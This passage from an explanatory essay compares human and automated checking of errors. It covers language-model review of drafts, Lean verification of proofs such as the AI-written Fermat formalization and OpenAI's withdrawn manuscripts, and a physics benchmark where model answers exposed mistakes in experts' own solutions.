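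Each combination had only 30 problems. Repeating a claim also singles it out, whereas a real reviewer has to find it first. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so the gain was mainly in reporting errors. By default, models adopted a wrong claim from outside at most 3.3% of the time, but they lost this resistance when told to trust the claim without checking it, which people with automation bias do without being told.

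If models are more critical of other people's text, it might help to paste a draft into a new chat and ask for a review there. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 drafts of computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors:

| Review | Planted errors found | Share of reported problems that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|
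| Same chat, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same chat, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New chat, draft only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| New chat, draft and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |

A review in a new chat did better than a second review in the same chat, but not clearly better than the first review. Song originally reported that it beat both, then narrowed the claim after failing to verify the records of one run. Some of the other reported problems may also have been real, since a draft can contain errors that nobody planted.

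Every method found less than 30% of the planted errors. In a new chat, the model found 48% of the wrong facts but only 13% of the errors about whether something would work in its intended setting, which are the most similar to forgetting that the car has to be at the car wash. Panko's students, working alone, found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet. The material was too different for a fair comparison, but the results give no reason to replace a human reader with a model's review of its own draft.

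A stronger model is not necessarily better at correcting its own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected theirs 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, possibly because the stronger model avoided the easy mistakes and was left with mostly hard ones to correct.

### Checking proofs line by line

Mathematics has a much stricter kind of check. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write both a theorem and its proof, and its checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Take this common slip with a minus sign:

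10 − (4 − 1) = 10 − 4 − 1

The left side is 7 and the right side is 5. A reader on page 80 of a long proof could easily miss a mistake like this if it were written in letters instead of numbers. The checker will reject it on any page, and it does not become less reliable when errors are rare. Lean also helps because no mathematician can personally check every result, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

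In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model. The company withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, some of them to repair proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expected people to find further errors.

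Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. So nobody had machine-checked the proofs that failed.

The three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew all lacked code, but on its own this is weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are safer. Three manuscripts chosen at random would all have lacked code about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17), and the real chance was higher because all three shared one error. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that the checker would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

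### What the checker cannot tell

A checked proof is a correct proof of whatever the code states, which may not be what the mathematician meant. Xena, a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would discover the mistake as soon as they tried to prove it.

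A slip in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally requires n to be at least 3 and also less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement has no exceptions and is trivially true. Lean would accept a very short, correct proof of it, but the proof would establish nothing about Fermat's theorem.

In OpenAI's release, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 results that included it did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, though a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper might assume that it covers the main result. Buzzard had no reason to expect the Lean statements for the other results to be wrong, but in November nobody had yet compared them all with the papers.

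People are usually good at this comparison. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that after about ten hours of classes he could confidently check that Lean versions of his own papers were correct, although he was probably the worst student on the course. Knowing exactly what his theorems were supposed to mean must have helped. Lean's standard library also has carefully checked definitions for most of undergraduate mathematics, so a reader doesn't have to check those again.

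The comparison is much harder when a theorem needs new definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that they are right, presumably because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

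The proofs can be far too long to read. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude produced 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this took about eleven days and left no unproved gaps. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the code, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. A person can read only the statement and its definitions, and let Lean check the steps.

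The checker is a program, so it can contain mistakes. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let an invalid proof through. As its creator points out (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*), only a small core of the software has to be trustworthy, and other programs can check an exported proof independently. An invalid proof would then have to exploit a flaw in every checker.

### When the expert's answer is the wrong one

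Physicists have no equally established way to check a whole argument, but they can compare answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions by the experts who contributed them. A typical one would take a leading expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other software, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 each.

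The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after the corrections Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate the experts' error rate from it.

Astra had solved the problems independently rather than reviewing anyone's work, and the disagreements showed the researchers where to look again. This partly avoids automation bias, because the experts had committed to an answer before they saw the model's. It also shows that a human answer key needs checking, which matters for any test that scores models above people.

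The method depends on the two solvers making different mistakes. If the expert and the model make the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody checks them further. This is particularly likely when both solvers are models. On one four-dimensional problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. Chandra and colleagues list this among the errors that an expert would find obvious.

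The researchers graded the answers by comparing them with a key rather than using a language model, which could have added errors of its own. To make this possible, they rewrote the questions so that most answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess. However, two questions did not specify all their conventions, so a number that differed from the key could also be correct, and the researchers had to adjust the key.

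The table compares people and automated checks by domain. Only the rows on graded answers and physics rest on people and models working on the same items:

| Domain | What is checked | Which does better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird sightings | Whether the species and number are plausible | Software at sorting, experts at deciding | How eBird works; no direct comparison |
| Research papers | Tortured phrases | Readers at finding new ones, software at finding repeats | Phrases that journals had published |
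| Research papers | Whether cited works exist | Software | Retraction Watch: an audit of 2.5 million papers, and editors who published at least nine faulty references |
| Child Benefit | Whether a claimant still lives in the UK | A second set of records, compared with staff who see only flight data | The employment check cleared 5,327 claimants in the rollout |
| Chatbot answers | Agreement with a known correct answer | About equal, if the grader's instructions fit the question | Li and colleagues: 89.7% agreement between model and person, 92.0% between two people |
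| Drafts | Errors that nobody has pointed out | Probably people | Song: under 30% found by a model; Panko: 63% found by students, in different material |
| Mathematics | Whether each step of a proof follows | Proof checker | How Lean works; the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code |
| Mathematics | Whether the code states the intended theorem | People who know the subject | Xena: about 38 of 290 results had code without the main theorem |
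| Physics | The result of a calculation | The best model at calculating, model and expert together at finding errors | Chandra and colleagues: 49 of 50 correct, and several expert solutions corrected |
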